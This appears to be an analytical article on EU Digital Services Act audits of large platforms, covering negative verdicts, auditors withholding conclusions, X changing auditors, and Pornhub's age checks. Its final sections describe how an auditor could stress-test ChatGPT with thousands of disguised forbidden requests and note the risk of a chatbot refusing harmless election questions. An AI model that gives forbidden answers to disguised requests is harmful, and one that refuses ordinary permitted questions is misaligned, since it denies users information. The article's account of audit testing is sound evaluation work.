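
The obvious objection is that this verdict misleads readers, because it treats a company with one late notice like a company that fails at most of its duties. Nearly everyone also gets the same result. If an auditor examined 60 duties and each had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be

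1 − 0.94⁶⁰ = 0.98

or 98 percent. In reality failures cluster, so a few services escape. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornographic live-streaming site, received the only fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The objection to the overall verdict is valid, but it doesn't discredit the audits, because the reports also give a separate conclusion for each duty. These conclusions are more informative than the verdict, provided that readers look at which duties a company failed.

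### What changed between the first two rounds

KPMG compared the audit reports published in late 2024 with those published in late 2025. The share of positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 percent, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it conducts such audits itself. In the first round, it audited TikTok and the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress.

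Some of the fall probably reflects better compliance, but some may come from how the shares are calculated. The three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 percent in both years, so the figures appear to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. That can make a company look better without any change in its behaviour. For example, suppose an audit of 100 duties has 11 negative conclusions. If the next auditor reaches no conclusion on five of those 11 and everything else stays the same, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6 percent. This can't explain the whole improvement, because auditors also withheld many conclusions in the first round.

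Moderation duties received the most negative conclusions in the second round. The table shows how the share of negative conclusions changed for some of these duties and for the related reporting duty.

| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what was decided and how to contest it | 15% | 43% |
| Process reports promptly and carefully | 36% | 14% |
| Give a statement of reasons to the affected user | 26% | 5% |
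| Report suspected threats to life or safety | 15% | 5% |
| Tell people who complain about a decision what the outcome was | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers | 0% | 23% |
| Publish complete transparency reports | 31% | 22% |

Nine of the 21 platforms failed, which is the 43 percent in the first row. This agrees with HateAid's finding, from outside the platforms, that many of its reports never received a decision. The failure rate may have risen from 15 percent because platforms got worse, but auditors may also have looked harder.

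The audits also help explain why platforms' transparency reports and the EU's database of decisions disagree. Auditors found duplicate statements of reasons, statements that never reached the database, and published figures that didn't match the company's internal data. They also noted that some reports lacked the required accuracy figures.

Rankings of companies are less reliable. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion, and in the second it had the largest share of them, 23 percent. But Wikipedia's auditor had graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

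### When auditors decline to judge

EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook. Half were about moderation, including the duties to process reports, explain decisions and let users complain. The European Commission was investigating Facebook at the time, and EY argued that it could not be confident in a conclusion because the investigation might produce significant evidence against the company that EY had not seen.

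The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. Albert, of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory research project, describes this guidance in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and suspects that the firms are also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

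Holznagel, whose criticism the Observatory also published, sees no legal basis for the practice. That goes slightly too far, because Article 37 allows an auditor to explain why it could not reach an opinion. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY lacked only whatever information the Commission might have. An auditor never knows everything a regulator might later find. If that were reason enough to withhold an opinion, audits would be least informative about the companies regulators suspect most.

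FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. Some concerned "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X presented the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to assess the risk of leaving those posts up too, but it had not. X said it had assessed the risks of its use of data in a separate document, but didn't provide it. FTI concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the dangers that a service creates for society as a whole.

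X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's investigation, legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry's guidance and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, citing the number of investigations, although none of the audit's conclusions were negative. The Commission's rules allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the same circumstances.

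Albert sees the change of auditor as an attempt to escape scrutiny. Nothing he cites proves X's motive, and changing auditors is legal. Some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect the auditor's independence. The timing is still suspicious, since 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports kept their auditor. Readers learn less about X's risks from the second report than from the first. The Commission could prevent this by stating that an investigation doesn't excuse auditors from reaching a conclusion, but it had not done so when Albert wrote.

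### Checking the paperwork on risk

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks matter most for moderation as a whole, because they cover thresholds, staffing and product design. They are also the hardest to audit. Auditors can easily check whether a platform sent a receipt, but nobody has settled how thorough a risk assessment must be.

Auditors mostly checked the process for rating risks. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons the company recorded for rating each risk as likely or severe. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever checked if the ratings were right. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

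EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. His argument is better, although a full test of YouTube's recommendation system would be a large research project, and a yearly audit has to cover dozens of other duties.

Companies must also assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it, a duty that has become more prominent since X launched Grok's image tools. Albert found that in the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry out such an assessment. None of these auditors said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide how large a risk must be to need an assessment.

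The Commission's rules require auditors to do more than confirm that a company planned, approved and documented its measures. Auditors must also consider whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and compare how the company handled the risks before and after introducing them. For a new hate speech classifier, that could mean measuring how often users saw hate speech in the month before its launch and the month after.

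### The 2026 reports, and whether users are safer

The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026, and some were still missing on December 1. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This round of audits was also due to add the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that have signed it, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact.

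Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that verification would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was not complying with its duty to protect minors. Unlike X, Pornhub kept its critical auditor, but it has not changed its position after two negative conclusions, and auditors have no power to impose the measures they recommend.

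The dispute also shows why compliance and safety need separate evidence. If Pornhub verified ages and half of its underage visitors moved to a site with worse material and no checks, Pornhub would comply better with the law, but those children might be worse off. If most of its underage visitors stopped looking for pornography instead, Pornhub's argument would fail. Testing this would require measuring what minors do before and after the change, including on other sites, which an audit of one company doesn't do.

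An auditor and a regulator can reach opposite conclusions even about compliance. Stripchat received a perfect result in an audit published in late 2025. On March 26, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other sites had failed to assess the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The finding isn't final, and it may not cover the same period as the audit.

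Many figures in the companies' own risk reports also measure activity instead of safety. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it isn't clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. X acknowledged that AI makes intimate fake images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as images that people make elsewhere and post on X, even though the Commission was investigating Grok for making them.

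Scott and Jahangir conclude that the reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. The audits have some value for users because they have shown that many platforms don't properly tell people about decisions. But an auditor who checked only response times would pass a platform that answered every complaint within 72 hours, even if half the answers were wrong.

### What an audit of ChatGPT would have to test

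On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act (DSA), with ChatGPT classed as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The three services had declared that they reached the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

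OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than Bing has, but less than half as many as Google Search. The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web.

The public might not see the first audit report on OpenAI until spring 2028. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, and the auditor has a year from then to finish. OpenAI may then take up to three more months to publish the report.

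OpenAI and its auditor will first have to settle which parts of ChatGPT the audit covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million are users of the search function and that many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Including it makes sense because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so an audit limited to searches could cover a dangerous answer taken from a website but miss the same answer generated without a search.

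Many of the moderation duties in the table above apply to platforms that host users' content but not to search engines. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is both a hosting platform and a search engine. It stores what users type and lets them build customised versions, called custom GPTs. The Commission designated it only as a search engine. An audit of ChatGPT may therefore mostly cover the duties to assess and reduce risk, which auditors have tested least.

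The Commission's rules already provide for language models. An auditor examining a chat function should first judge the company's own controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. To assess the risk of illegal content, the auditor could send ChatGPT thousands of requests it should refuse, including disguised ones, and have experts judge the answers. The auditor would also have to send harmless requests on the same subjects, because the rules require particular attention to fundamental rights, and a chatbot that refuses every question about an election would restrict access to information.

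A convincing test would have to be large. If ChatGPT gives a forbidden answer to a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take about 72,000 tests. The result would apply only to the version tested and to requests like those in the sample. Outside researchers have found unannounced changes in how OpenAI's models handle sensitive topics, so an auditor would need to repeat at least some tests during the year.

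A chatbot is easier to audit than a social network in one way, because the auditor can send the same requests to a test copy with a filter on and then off, and measure what the filter changes. The same comparison isn't possible for Facebook, because nobody can rerun a month of it without its moderators. A chatbot's auditor can also use OpenAI's records to choose requests that resemble what people really ask.

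### What the UK does instead

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 doesn't require a yearly independent audit. Instead, the regulator, Ofcom, decides when to examine a company more closely. It can demand information, make the company run a test while Ofcom watches the results remotely, inspect the company's premises and interview staff. It can also order a report by an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". The company pays, even if Ofcom appoints the expert.

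An expert chosen by Ofcom has less reason to please the company than an auditor the company can replace, and can spend months on one question, such as how a classifier treats posts in Welsh. But the expert reports to Ofcom rather than the public, and a company that never attracts Ofcom's attention may never face such a review. The European Commission has similar powers under Article 72 of the DSA, and can appoint its own experts and order access to algorithms. The Commission could use these powers to examine the duties on which X's auditor declined to reach a conclusion.
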